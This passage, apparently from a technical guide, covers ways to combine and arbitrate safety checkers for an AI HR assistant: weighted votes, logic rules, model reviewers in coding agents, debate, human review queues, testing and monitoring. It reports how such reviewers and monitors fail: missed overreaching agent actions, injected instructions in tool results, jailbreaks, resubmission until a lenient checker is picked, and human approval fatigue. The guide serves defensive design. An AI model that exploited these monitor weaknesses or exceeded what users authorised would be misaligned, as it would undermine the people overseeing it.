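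Now suppose one of the three checkers catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. If it blocks a request that the other two allow, the probability of a violation is 5.2%, so the request stays blocked. If it allows a request that the other two block, the probability is 1.6%, so the request goes through. The better checker decides every case, so the company could save the cost of the other two.

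Weights can't compensate for shared mistakes, though. In Kohli's tests, weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score on the main dataset only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* gives practical reasons to prefer an equal vote among three models: it needs no extra data to set weights, people can understand it, and it avoids weights that fit only the examples used to set them.

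### Learning the weights from feedback

Error rates change as traffic changes, so fixed weights can become outdated. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, proposed updating them in use. AEGIS, an early design from NVIDIA, gives every checker, or "expert", a weight of 1. For each case, it picks one expert at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and applies that expert's verdict. After feedback arrives, it adjusts every expert's weight:

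new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The loss measures how wrong the expert was, and the learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one, and η is 0.05, the value used in one of the tests. If three experts made 5, 10 and 45 errors in 100 cases, their weights would be 0.78, 0.61 and 0.11. AEGIS would then pick them 52%, 41% and 7% of the time.

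The method has a mathematical guarantee about regret, which is the difference between its expected total loss and that of the best single expert in hindsight. For *T* cases and *K* experts, regret grows no faster than a constant times

√(*T* × log *K*)

Without the constant, this is about 105 for three experts and 10,000 cases, or 1% of the cases. For a million cases, it is about 0.1%. AEGIS therefore does nearly as well as the best expert in the long run, even if nobody knows beforehand which one that is. But it isn't guaranteed to do better than the best expert. If all the experts miss the same violation, regret doesn't increase.

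The guarantee also depends on how the company defines loss. If every error counts equally, a checker that allows everything makes only 500 errors in the HR assistant's 100,000 daily requests. A checker that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate requests makes 5,025, so the weights would shift towards the checker that allows everything. Under HR's valuation, a miss has a loss of 1 and a false refusal has a loss of 0.05. The total daily loss is then 500 for the checker that allows everything and about 299 for the other, so the weights would shift towards the better checker.

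The feedback is harder to provide. Ghosh and colleagues expect it to come from a safety compliance team or, less ideally, a judge model, and they used GPT-4 as the judge in their test. If the HR company reviewed 500 random requests a day at two minutes each, the daily review would take almost 17 hours and find only two or three violations. Relying on complaints would take less work, but it would gradually bias the weights toward the most permissive checker, because employees complain about false refusals and rarely report a violation that went through.

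Ghosh and colleagues suggest reducing the work by alternating two phases. All the experts run and receive feedback during a short phase, and then the best expert works alone for a much longer one while people monitor it. This also reduces computation, but the company has only one checker most of the time, so the method is closer to choosing a checker than to combining several.

Two of the experts in AEGIS were versions of Llama Guard, one trained to treat ambiguous cases as unsafe and the other to treat them as safe. Feedback on such cases mostly shows which policy the reviewer prefers. In the HR company, the owner of the policy should openly decide how to treat ambiguous cases instead of letting the weights determine it.

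Picking experts at random also means that the same email could pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. This would be hard to explain to employees, and someone whose email was blocked could resubmit it until a more lenient expert was picked. Ghosh and colleagues argue that randomness makes attacks harder because the attacker can't tell which expert will decide, but they didn't test this. The HR company could instead use the learned weights in an ordinary weighted vote. The same verdicts would then always lead to the same decision until the weights were next updated, but the regret guarantee for random selection wouldn't automatically apply.

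### Combining scores by logic

Votes discard information if the checkers return scores. Suppose an email scores 0.45 on a classifier for pay disclosure, a classifier for unusual recipients, and a general safety guard. With a threshold of 0.5, all three would vote to allow it. Taking the highest score would allow it too, even though a possible disclosure to an unusual recipient deserves more concern than either sign alone.

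Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, combine such scores with logical rules. The HR company's rules might be "if the email discloses pay, it is unsafe" and "if the recipient is unusual, it is unsafe", each with a weight of 1. The system considers every combination of true and false statements. It multiplies the probabilities that the classifiers give to the statements, then multiplies the result by exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold), much as ShieldAgent does for actions. These are the combinations in which the email is safe:

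| Discloses pay? | Unusual recipient? | Probability from the scores | Rules that hold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.166 | Both | 0.166 × e² = 1.23 |
| Yes | No | 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.136 | One | 0.136 × e = 0.37 |
| No | Yes | 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.136 | One | 0.136 × e = 0.37 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.111 | Neither | 0.11 |

These add up to 2.08. If the email is unsafe, both rules hold whatever else is true, so the total for those combinations is 0.45 × e², or 3.33. The probability that the email is unsafe is therefore 3.33 / (3.33 + 2.08), or about 62%, and the application would block it.

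Across six safety datasets, R²-Guard had an average AUPRC of 0.869, compared with 0.816 for taking the highest category score from the same classifiers. AUPRC summarises how well a guard separates unsafe from safe text across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. R²-Guard's logic added almost no time. This is good evidence that related categories contain information that is lost when only the highest score is used, although the classifiers are now old.

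Kang and Li also report that R²-Guard detected about 99% of jailbreaks in a separate test, while taking the maximum score detected 75%. That result is less informative because the test contained only harmful prompts, so it couldn't measure false refusals. Rules that conclude "it is unsafe" and have positive weights can raise the general guard's score but never lower it. They can't clear a legitimate email that the general guard has wrongly flagged, and they may push others over the threshold.

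Someone also has to write the rules by hand. The number of combinations doubles with each statement, so 20 statements give more than a million. Kang and Li keep this manageable by grouping related categories and working through one group at a time, which took 6% as long as the full calculation, with comparable accuracy. They can learn the rules' weights from simulated scores, without labelled examples. The HR company would still have to test the result on its own emails, because two classifiers that react to the same phrase would count one piece of evidence twice.

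## Sending conflicts to a model or a person

Votes and scores only combine the checkers' conclusions, so they don't help when a conflict depends on a fact that none of the checkers had. Suppose Lee asks the assistant to send the pay-review team "what they need for my people", and the model attaches the salaries of all 12 people who have reported to him this year. The recipient rule allows the email, but the content check blocks it because Lee's request doesn't clearly cover all 12 salaries. If the strictest verdict wins, the email isn't sent and the pay-review team receives none of the salaries.

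An arbiter is a model or person that resolves a conflict by examining the specific case. It could read the reason for the block, find that only nine of the 12 employees still report to Lee, and propose an email with just those nine salaries. A fixed rule can choose "allow" or "block", but it can't propose a narrower action like this unless someone wrote it down beforehand.

### What the arbiter receives and may decide

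Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can already send a risky action to an arbiter, a second model, instead of asking the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex gets a condensed record of the conversation, including relevant tool results, and the exact action that needs approval. It can look up missing facts but can't widen the agent's permissions. If it refuses, it gives a reason and tells the agent to find a safer method rather than work around the refusal.

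Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's own text, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain injected instructions. Adding both made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Giving it only the tool calls reduced misses further, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without tool results, however, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up.

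The HR company can reduce this drawback by letting the arbiter look up facts in the company's own records. Its specification might be:

| Part | For the HR assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Verdicts | Each checker's verdict and reason, and any missing verdicts |
| Evidence | The employee's original message, the exact draft and its attachments, with labels in place of salaries |
| Policy | The current text of the conflicting policies, with their owners |
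| Lookups | The organisation chart and the list of employees under review, read-only |
| Allowed outcomes | Allow once, propose a narrower action, ask the employee a question, block, or send to a person |
| Limits it can't override | Payroll access, permitted recipients, legal holds, the task's budget |
| No answer in time | Hold the action |

Code should enforce the limits before the arbiter receives the case. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the deny rules first, then the allow rules, and sending only what remains to a person for approval. Any narrower action that the arbiter proposes must go through all the checks again. To prevent endless retries, Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

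Policy owners need to be able to edit the arbiter's instructions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents because users may have little or no control over the reviewing model, though OpenAI lets companies replace part of its reviewer's policy.

### A single model as judge

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method for four and asked the user about the other three. The reviewer therefore rarely interrupts people, but these figures don't show whether all 713 approvals were right. On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's request.

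Anthropic's reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. The second stage cut false refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The HR company's arbiter could make the same mistake if Dana writes "send Lee my details" and the draft includes her sick leave.

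Vague requests may be much harder to judge. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 deliberately varied scenarios, in which Claude Code let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped. Some of the 142 never reached the reviewer, but it still missed 70.3% of those that did. BestHub's account is second-hand, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification. The result is a reason to have the arbiter ask a question when a request is vague, but not a reliable estimate of the error rate.

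### Debate among checkers

In a debate, models argue about a case before they or a judge decide it. *CourtGuard* (2025) has one model argue that a text is a prompt injection and another argue that it isn't, and a third model rules. Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, use a longer procedure to decide whether a household robot should follow an instruction:

1. Several models, three in the main comparison, each label the instruction safe or unsafe and give their reasons.
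2. A critic scores each answer from 0 to 100 on its logic (*L*), the risks it identifies (*R*), its evidence (*E*) and its clarity (*C*).
3. The debaters read one another's answers, the scores and the critic's comments, and may change their own answers.
4. The debate ends when they all agree. If they still disagree after the last round, the majority decides.

The critic combines its scores like this:

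score = 0.3*L* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*E* + 0.1*C*

A debater who objects to a metal bowl in a microwave might get scores of 90, 80, 90 and 70, for an overall score of 85. One who objects to a ceramic bowl because of a broken wire that nobody mentioned might get 60, 70, 10 and 90, for an overall score of 51.

With GPT-4o, MADRA rejected 96.8% of dangerous instructions and 15.3% of safe ones. A single model with a safety prompt rejected 92.9% of dangerous instructions and 23.8% of safe ones, so the debate reduced both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues attribute about five percentage points of improvement to the critic and say that a weak critic makes the system much worse. Their results don't consistently support the claim about weak critics. On their own benchmark, with the same debaters, the system made fewer errors of both kinds with a GPT-3.5 critic than with a critic from the GPT-4o family.

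In October 2026, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* independently tested MADRA in a simulated home, using 300 dangerous instructions, five attack methods and 300 safe tasks. The table compares MADRA with a text-only version of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which makes one quick judgement before the robot starts planning. The delay ratio is the time a safe task takes with the guard divided by the time it takes without the guard.

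| Guard | Robot's planning model | Dangerous instructions missed | Harm done | Delay ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | GPT-4o | All | 47.7% | 1 |
| MADRA | GPT-4o | 22.1% | 13.4% | 2.67 |
| Llama Guard | GPT-4o | 40.0% | 20.1% | At most 1.15 |
| None | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All | 41.9% | 1 |
| MADRA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 24.6% | 4.70 |
| Llama Guard | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.3% | 17.7% | At most 2.22 |

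Debate was clearly safer than the single classifier with GPT-4o, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 it was less safe and made more false refusals (5.7% against 2.7%). The often-cited advantage of deliberation therefore depended on the rest of the system. Debate added a substantial delay with both models.

Wang and colleagues report that a debate takes 10 to 15 seconds, uses about 5,000 tokens and costs about $0.05 with GPT-4o. Debating every request to the HR assistant would cost $5,000 a day. If 2% of requests led to a conflict, debating only those would cost $100 a day, which is acceptable if debate makes better decisions than a vote.

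Debate may not improve accuracy over a vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate among equally capable agents that update their beliefs from one another's answers. Their average accuracy is a martingale, a quantity whose expected value stays the same from one round to the next. If the agents start at 80% accuracy, some debates will help and others will hurt, but the expected accuracy stays at 80%. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) points to a competing analysis in which debate can beat a vote if at least one agent gives an answer that fits the truth well. In the HR assistant, that is most likely when one checker has evidence the others lack, and giving that evidence to a single arbiter would take fewer model calls than a debate.

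### Negotiation and mediation

Negotiating agents look for a compromise instead of deciding which of them is right. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated power grid. One agent's goal was to minimise cost by running diesel generators and discharging batteries when electricity was expensive. The other's goal was to save fuel and keep the batteries charged. The agents either negotiated directly, worked through a mediating model, or submitted proposals to a fixed procedure.

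The procedure calculates a weighted average of the proposals and asks for new ones. From the second round, each agent's weight is

distance of its first proposal from the last average / distance of its current proposal from the last average

An agent that started four units away and has moved to within two gets a weight of 2, so the procedure rewards compromise. If the agents don't agree within ten rounds, the last average becomes the decision. The table gives average success over 20 trials, where 1 means that an agent got its best possible outcome:

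| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the outcomes steadier and fairer but less efficient. They judged the gain in fairness, which doesn't appear in these averages, from the spread of individual trials. All the trials concerned the same hour of the same simulated day.

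This study concerns resources that agents can split, such as a battery's output, rather than safety verdicts. A privacy checker shouldn't compromise with an email agent by agreeing to disclose part of a salary. A procedure that gives more weight to flexible agents would also favour the checker that withdrew its objection. The HR company could use negotiation for quantities with no single correct value, such as each optional check's share of a limited token budget.

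### Objections to model arbiters

An arbiter may have the same blind spots as the checkers. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Kohli found with nine judges. Discussion can lead them to share even more mistakes. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate was little better than the first vote, and that the agents more often ended up unanimous and wrong. The HR company should therefore record each checker's verdict before any discussion and not treat later agreement as independent confirmation.

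A panel of models can also be nearly as accurate as human experts overall but miss more toxic prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) compared a panel of three older models with human experts at sorting safe prompts from toxic ones. The panel was 93% accurate and the experts 94%, but the panel passed 16% of the toxic prompts as safe, twice the experts' rate. The best way to address this is to give the arbiter new evidence instead of more opinions, such as an organisation chart, which can be out of date but doesn't share a language model's blind spots.

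Debate also appears unusually sensitive to how an attack is phrased. In the robot benchmark with DeepSeek-V3.2, MADRA missed between 28% and 74% of dangerous instructions, depending on the attack method. Clear policy text may help. *CourtGuard* (2026), a different system from the earlier one of the same name, bases its debate on written policy. On one difficult set of attacks it had an F1 of 91.4, compared with 35.6 for a single judge and 44.4 for several agents voting, all with the same underlying model. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the policy text from the effect of the debate.

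The order in which the arbiter reads the verdicts might also affect its decision, but neither Anthropic nor Trębacz and colleagues report a test of this. The company can run a close case twice, with the verdicts in opposite orders, and send it to a person if the decision changes. This takes one extra call and doesn't catch an arbiter that is wrong both times.

A fluent agent might win an argument that it should lose. Wang and colleagues argue that judging an argument is easier than producing one. But *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that weaker models judged argument quality poorly and that majority pressure discouraged agents from correcting mistakes. Anthropic's tests support a better solution, withholding the acting agent's arguments. The HR company can apply this to its checkers by having them submit a reason from a fixed list and a pointer to the evidence.

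An arbiter may write a convincing reason for a guess. The company can require it to cite a sentence from the policy and a record for each fact, and code can confirm that both exist. This catches invented evidence but doesn't prove that the evidence led to the decision or was sufficient. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, often found a real sign of consent that didn't cover the action. For actions that can't be undone, the arbiter should require consent that names the recipient and the data.

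### The human review queue

People can make judgements that a company wouldn't leave to a model, but their time is limited. Suppose 2% of the HR assistant's requests end in a conflict that the fixed rules don't settle, and a person needs three minutes for each:

100,000 × 0.02 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a day

Reviewing 2,000 cases a day would take about 17 full-time people, each spending six hours a day on reviews. Ten people could review only 1,200, so the queue would grow by 800 cases a day.

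Waits become long even before reviewers run out of time. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying case lengths, the average wait for one reviewer who is busy a share *u* of the time is

3 minutes × *u* / (1 − *u*)

This is three minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 12 minutes at 80% and 57 minutes at 95%. One reviewer who is busy for half of an eight-hour day can handle 80 cases. To stay at that level, the company has to settle the other 1,920 in some other way, for example:

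| How the company settles the conflict | Cases a day |
| --- | --- |
| Owners rewrite policies that repeatedly conflict | 900 |
| The employee confirms or corrects the action | 600 |
| The model arbiter decides | 420 |
| A person reviews the case | 80 |

The 600 confirmations are a small burden, because each of the 20,000 employees would get one about every 33 days. The 80 reviews are a bigger problem if they all go to the same person.

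### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while the model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

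Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. An HR specialist reviewing a colleague's pay would probably do better. But other evidence supports the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that human review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 148 actions that went beyond the user's task ran under policies that participants had written, and the participants had approved 133 of these actions when asked.

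The HR company should therefore divide the 80 cases among four people. A case should go to a reviewer only if a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and the decision needs authority or knowledge that neither the employee nor the arbiter has. Dana can confirm whom she meant to email, but HR has to decide whether a deputy may see the team's salaries during her holiday. The company should block clear violations without review, since review would only add the risk that someone approves one by mistake.

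Reviewers also need to see more than the proposed action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. An email containing one salary looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows it is the twelfth such email that day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing reviewers a plain summary of the action, whether it is reversible, and the steps that led to it. The reviewer can then approve, reject or modify the action.

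### While a case waits

While the disputed action and its dependent steps are on hold, the assistant can continue with unrelated work. If Lee asked for a leave summary as well as the pay-review email, he can have it immediately. The assistant should tell him what is on hold, who will decide and when to expect an answer. Urgent cases can go first, but a missed deadline shouldn't count as approval. If nobody answers, the email stays on hold and the case goes to a deputy.

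Facts can change while an email waits for approval, so the application should run the access and recipient rules again before sending it. Approval should also be narrow. In Codex, a user can overrule a refusal only for that exact action and one retry, and the reviewing model may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

### Turning decisions into policy

If reviewers decide the same question every week, the company needs a rule for it. Suppose they have let 20 deputies see team salaries while covering for their managers during a pay review, and refused five who were covering for less than a day. HR could write a policy that gives a deputy access when the manager has a recorded absence of at least one day, and removes that access when the manager returns. Code can apply that policy, so these cases no longer need a reviewer.

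The software shouldn't make this change automatically. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure, so a long series of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a considered preference. The policy's owner should read a sample of the cases, including the refusals, and write down the facts that distinguished the refusals from the approvals. The owner should then apply the draft rule to all 25 cases and examine any where the result differs from the original decision, because either could be wrong. Once the owner approves the rule, the company should update the arbiter's policy text and the code together.

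## Testing the whole system and monitoring it in use

The HR company has chosen its checks and a way to settle their conflicts, but it doesn't yet know how well they work together. It should test each checker alone, then the pairs that share data or can disagree, and then the whole assistant. Faults are easiest to find in the first stage, where only one component can be responsible.

### Checkers, pairs and complete tasks

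Each checker needs its own test cases, both violating and legitimate, including borderline ones. For the recipient rule, one borderline case might be an email to someone who managed the employee until yesterday. A checker that passes these tests may still fail inside the assistant, where its input looks different.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached, as in an application that retrieves documents. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. When the guards judged answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The guard that was second most stable on requests was the least stable on answers, so a company should test a guard on the job it will do.

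The HR company can test a checker without labels by running it on the same message with and without passages from the leave policy, and having a person examine only the cases where the verdict changes. This test won't find cases that the checker gets wrong both times.

An email request can go through nine checks, counting the recipient rule and the content check, and nine checks form 36 pairs. Most of these pairs never affect each other. The company could start with four that do:

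| Pair | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Redaction and injection screening | Screen the same documents before and after redaction, and compare the verdicts |
| Redaction and source support | Check answers that contain the leave contact's name |
| Recipient rule and content check | Send drafts that only one of the two should block |
| Content check and traffic limit | Send a draft that fails every time, and see whether the task ends with the right explanation |

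The last stage tests complete tasks, using invented employees in a copy of the payroll database. These tests check whether any forbidden email left and whether legitimate ones arrived with the right figures. Testing each part separately can't predict this, because a redactor changes what other checkers read, and a block prompts the acting model to write a new draft, which may pass. The results for the whole system can differ greatly from those for its parts, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found when they combined seven safeguards.

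### Setting a target

A target has to limit both successful attacks and failures on harmless tasks. Kachuee and colleagues aimed to minimize the attack success rate while keeping the success rate on harmless tasks at or above the lower end of the unprotected system's 95% confidence interval. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the unprotected system completed 50.0% of harmless tasks (±2.1 points), so the minimum was 47.9%, which MAS-Guard met with 48.4%.

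Their 1% limit on false flags is a separate target that applies to each expert, not the whole system. Within that limit, they tuned the experts' prompts for the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless cases allowed.

The criterion for harmless tasks is easy to apply but can miss real losses. A drop of 2.1 points would pass, and in the HR assistant that would mean about 2,090 more failed requests a day. The problem is worse in small tests, because their wider intervals make the criterion easier to meet. On the ACIArena benchmark, which had only 99 harmless tasks, the unprotected system with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the acting model scored 57.6%, give or take 9.8 points. A defence could therefore ruin a sixth of the tasks that the agent would otherwise complete and still pass. This gives anyone choosing the size of a test an incentive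 to make it small.

The HR company should instead decide beforehand how large a loss it will accept, and run the same tasks with and without the checks. Suppose it accepts a loss of one percentage point and tests 3,000 legitimate tasks. Without the checks, the assistant completes 20 tasks that it fails with them, and with the checks it completes 8 that it fails without them. The net loss is 12 tasks, or 0.4 points, with a 95% margin of about

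1.96 × √(20 + 8) / 3,000 = 0.35 points

The loss is therefore probably below 0.75 points, which is acceptable. If the company had used different tasks for the two runs and completed about 80% of each set, the margin would have been about two points, too wide to tell whether the loss was acceptable.

### How many cases to test

The rule of thumb for error-free tests, 3/*n*, approximates an exact limit. If a system misses a share *p* of violations, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

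*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 cases this is about 1%, and for 3,000 it is about 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact minimum for 1% as 299. Any errors increase the number needed:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate of at most 1% | Cases needed to show a rate of at most 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,740 |
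| 2 | about 630 | about 6,290 |

If the company wants to be 95% confident about several checks at once, it has to divide the 5% chance of being wrong among them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes this method for checks on financial documents. With five checks, each gets a 1% chance of being wrong, and the number of error-free cases needed to show that a check's error rate is at most 1% rises from 299 to 459.

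A safety check can pass every test in a small category and still have a high miss rate. *Carolina Guide* (2026) presents a university assistant that answers questions about academic policy, much as the HR assistant does about leave. Its guardrail correctly refused all three test requests that involved personal data, but by the formula above, three successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%.

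The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten violations may provide little more evidence than ten cases. Readers also need to know what the test counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. One report concerns repeated runs of a single task, while another counts tasks that each allowed 30 attempts, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

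A test with no failures is good evidence against common faults but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts with no failures. This result lowers the odds of a 1% failure rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but it lowers the odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 1.3. For rare, serious faults, Kaur recommends a procedure that often exposes a fault when it exists and seldom reports one when it doesn't, since this adds more evidence than a longer list of prompts. The HR company could have a skilled tester spend a day trying to make the system reveal one salary to the wrong person.

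Violating test cases are also harder to collect than legitimate ones. Only 0.5% of the HR assistant's traffic breaks policy, so finding 300 violations by reading random requests would mean reading about 60,000. The company therefore has to write most of its violating cases or take them from past incidents. It can sample legitimate requests from real traffic, with suitable privacy protection. To count false refusals, it only has to review the requests that the checks would block.

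### Removing checkers and causing faults

Removing one checker at a time and repeating the complete tests shows how much each one contributes, as in MAS-Guard's ablation. Suppose the HR company runs 300 violating and 3,000 legitimate cases and gets these invented results:

| Checker removed | Additional violations missed, of 300 | Legitimate requests no longer refused, of 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
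| Injection screener | 21 | 9 |
| Recipient rule | 14 | 1 |
| Content check | 9 | 6 |
| Policy check | 2 | 17 |

Each violating test case represents about 1.7 violations a day (500/300), and each legitimate one represents about 33 requests a day. HR considers a miss as bad as 20 false refusals, so one additional miss in this test is about as bad as one additional false refusal. The first three checkers are therefore worth keeping. The policy check prevents about three misses a day but causes about 560 false refusals, so it needs repair or a narrower scope.

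If two checkers catch the same violations, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both would be a mistake. The company should remove one and repeat the tests before considering removing the other.

The orchestrator needs its own test, using artificial conflicts between checkers. Developers can create these by replacing the real checkers with short scripts that return chosen verdicts. If four checkers judge an email, and each can allow it, change it, ask for confirmation, block it or return nothing, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations. No model has to run, so the company can test every combination and compare the orchestrator's decision with the one the policy owners approved beforehand.

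To test the defaults for missing verdicts, the company should delay each checker past its deadline, crash it, and have it return a malformed verdict, then repeat these faults with two checkers failing together. A late "allow" must not release an email that the application has already held. These tests should use the deadlines planned for live use. Kachuee and colleagues allowed 45 seconds per event in their benchmarks, far longer than most employees would wait. With a shorter deadline, more checks would time out, and because MAS-Guard then lets the event through, it might miss more attacks than the published results suggest.

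### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new check runs on live traffic and the system records its verdicts without enforcing them. MAS-Guard has a setting for this. The existing checks stay in force, so employees notice no change. The company learns how often the new check would have stopped them.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a trial of a checker that reads the output of a working agent system and looks for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible text. The first run in shadow mode exposed a systematic false alarm, and after Wu corrected it, the checker ran for 26 days without another. Wu set the conditions for enforcement before looking at the shadow data, because people who build a checker want it to succeed. The HR company could require a trial of a full month, so that it includes a payday, with no more than one wrongly flagged email in 1,000.

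Wu's checker then ran in enforcing mode for 12 days and flagged nothing. Wu reports its precision (the share of flags that are correct) as undefined, since a quiet period doesn't show that a checker works. Enforcing mode had once silently done nothing during development. The company should therefore submit a known violation through a test account after switching on a check, and every week from then on, to confirm that the assistant blocks it.

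Shadow mode can't show what happens after a block, such as whether the model writes a worse draft or the employee gives up, so the next step is a limited release, perhaps to 200 of the 20,000 employees. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this order for safety-critical control systems, with full release only after engineers have tested how to undo the change.

### What to log for each decision

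A reviewer should be able to work out from the log what each checker decided and which rule settled the case. For Lee's email with Omar's salary, which the privacy officer's ban blocked, the log might contain:

| What to record | Entry for Lee's email |
| --- | --- |
| Event | Request number, time, proposed email, fingerprint of the exact draft |
| Checks selected | Recipient rule, content check, leak check; source support skipped because the assistant retrieved no policy passages |
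| Verdicts | For each checker: its version, verdict, reason from the fixed list, and time taken |
| Evidence | The versions of the policies and organisation chart, and whether the application shortened any input |
| Missing verdicts | None; otherwise the fault and the default applied |
| Deciding rule | "Most restrictive wins", with its version, and the privacy officer's ban |
| Override | None; otherwise who decided, what that person saw, and when the exception ends |
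| Outcome | Email not sent, later steps held, Lee informed |

The entries should use placeholders for salaries and note whether each check was in shadow mode. They should also include every "allow", since otherwise a reviewer can't tell a check that approved the email from one that never ran. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, each of the four stages makes an explicit decision, and every decision is recorded in a "Decision Trace".

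A script can test the log by applying the precedence rule to the recorded verdicts and checking that the result matches the recorded decision. To find actions that never reached a check, the HR company can compare the log with a separate record, as Toyoda and colleagues did. For emails, that record could be the mail server's list of sent messages, where any email without a matching approval in the log got past the checks.

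### Signs of trouble

A system that passed every test can get worse without anyone changing it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives two reasons why a safety classifier's verdicts can be wrong in use: training fixed its idea of what is unsafe, which may differ from the company's policy, and the traffic changes as people find new uses and attackers adapt. The company should watch for these signs:

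| Sign | Likely causes | What to examine first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two checkers disagree more often | New kinds of request, a changed model or policy, an attack on one checker | Recent disagreements and version changes |
| One checker causes most blocks | A threshold that is too strict, a fault in the other checkers, or one common violation | A random sample of its blocks |
| People repeatedly overrule the same check | An outdated policy, a missing exception, or reviewers who approve without reading | The overruled cases, with the policy's owner |
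| Delay keeps growing | Longer inputs, repeated drafts, an overloaded server, or hostile content | The slowest 5% of calls and the number of timeouts |
| A checker stops blocking anything | A broken connection, or a violation that no longer occurs | The weekly test violation |

The number of blocks by each checker can be misleading if checks run in sequence and stop at the first failure, because each violation is counted only for the first checker that catches it, even if later ones would have caught it too. Growing delay is a safety problem as well as a nuisance if the system lets events through when a check times out.

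Disagreement between classifiers is useful to monitor because the company can measure it without knowing which one is right. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends running a second classifier beside the first, measuring how often they disagree on harmless traffic, and raising an alert only if disagreement stays above a threshold. Suppose the HR company compares two classifiers on 5,000 requests a day, and they normally disagree on 2%, or 100. Chance alone would rarely push this above 130, so two days in a row above 130 would justify an investigation. An attack that both classifiers miss wouldn't raise the figure.

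People should also read the assistant's output regularly. Someone in HR could do this for half an hour a week. In an earlier study of the same agent system, Wu found that people reading the output as users discovered about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. But 16 of the 24 failures Wu later labelled left nothing in the output for a reader to notice.

### When to remove a checker

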